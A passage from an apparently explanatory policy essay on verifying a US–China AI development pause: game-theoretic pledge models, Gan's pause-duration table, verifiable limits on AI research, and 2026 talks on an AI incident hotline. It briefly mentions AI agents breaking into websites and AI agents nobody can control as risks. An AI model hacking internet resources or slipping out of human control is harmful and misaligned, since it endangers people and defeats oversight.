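But side two has a reason to break its pledge. Once side one has given 36, side two does best by giving 27, which raises its own payoff by 81 and cuts side one's by about 202. The pledge therefore works only if side one can check what side two gives and respond.

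Suppose that the two sides contribute every year and that cheating, if discovered, ends the arrangement, so both go back to giving 30. The cheat then loses 90 a year. If the arrangement would otherwise have lasted ten more years, a 9 per cent chance of discovery is enough to cancel out the gain of 81 from cheating, but if it would have lasted only one more year, the chance has to be 90 per cent. Verification also can't cost either side more than 90 a year, because neither would pay more than that to keep the agreement going.

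Gan applies the same test to a pause in AI development. Both countries will keep to the pause if the monitoring needed to deter a secret advance costs no more than either gains from it, although both racing is also an equilibrium. In his model, monitoring becomes more expensive over time because computing capacity keeps growing while development is paused. A follower that cheats at the start of the pause needs 12 months to reach the level at which the frontier was frozen, but one that cheats two years later needs less than six. The longer the pause lasts, the less time the leader has to discover cheating and respond.

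| Gan's example | How long the pause can last |
|---|---|
| Original assumptions | 18.9 months |
| Both sides also do verified safety research | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It can't start |

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed a five-year pause between the United States and China from 2035. None of the periods in the table is that long. Gan's figures come from a scenario and are not estimates of the two countries' real capabilities, so the direction of the effects is more useful than the dates. For example, more equal rivals need more monitoring. A follower with as much computing capacity as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

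Some promises about AI are easier to check than others. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) gives the example of an agreement to limit computer code to 5 per cent of a model's training data, which inspectors could check by identifying and classifying the data. An agreement could also require a model to score below some limit on tests of its ability to do AI research, but a low score is weaker evidence because nobody can yet establish an upper limit on what a model can do. A matching pledge should therefore depend more on things inspectors can count, such as chips or training data, than on claims about capability.

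### The United States and China

The American and Chinese governments have started to talk about AI, but they have published nothing that works like a matching pledge. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue at a summit in Beijing in May 2026, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said one aim was to keep powerful models away from non-state actors.

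At a second summit, in Washington in September, the United States and China agreed on talks about the risks and benefits of AI and on a channel for reporting AI incidents. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry confirmed both. The American side calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the announcement did not specify which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

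In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the policy analyst Paul Triolo says each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then need a common threshold for notifying each other. He suggests a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites or other internet resources in either country.

Such a channel could stop one country from mistaking an accident for an attack. In the arming game, this would help under complements, where a country with a cost of 4 arms if it thinks its rival is more than 50 per cent likely to arm. A message that lowers its estimate from 60 to 40 per cent would persuade it not to arm. Under substitutes, the same message would persuade it to arm, because it would expect to catch its rival unprepared.

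The rival must also have a reason to believe the message. Even a country that plans to arm wants its rival to stay unarmed, so a peaceful message alone is weak evidence of its intentions. *The Hobbesian Trap* shows that talks can still make peace very likely if the gain from catching the other side unarmed is small enough. That condition may be hard to meet in AI. In VOA's report, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, says the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder.

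Bessent has also said that the talks could cover AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. In November, he said that the dialogue had begun, that the two countries were setting up the incident channel, and that he expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

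Test methods are a shared good, so each country has a reason to send a reluctant delegate and let the other do more of the work. The two governments could weaken that reason by trading methods one for one, each handing over its next method only after it had received and tried the other's. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests a similar exchange of information about the locations of major data centres and the capabilities of each side's AI systems. It argues that this would prepare the ground for verification and help each country judge whether its rival was close to building something catastrophically dangerous. Data-centre locations would be easier to exchange first, because each side could check the other's against satellite images before disclosing more of its own.
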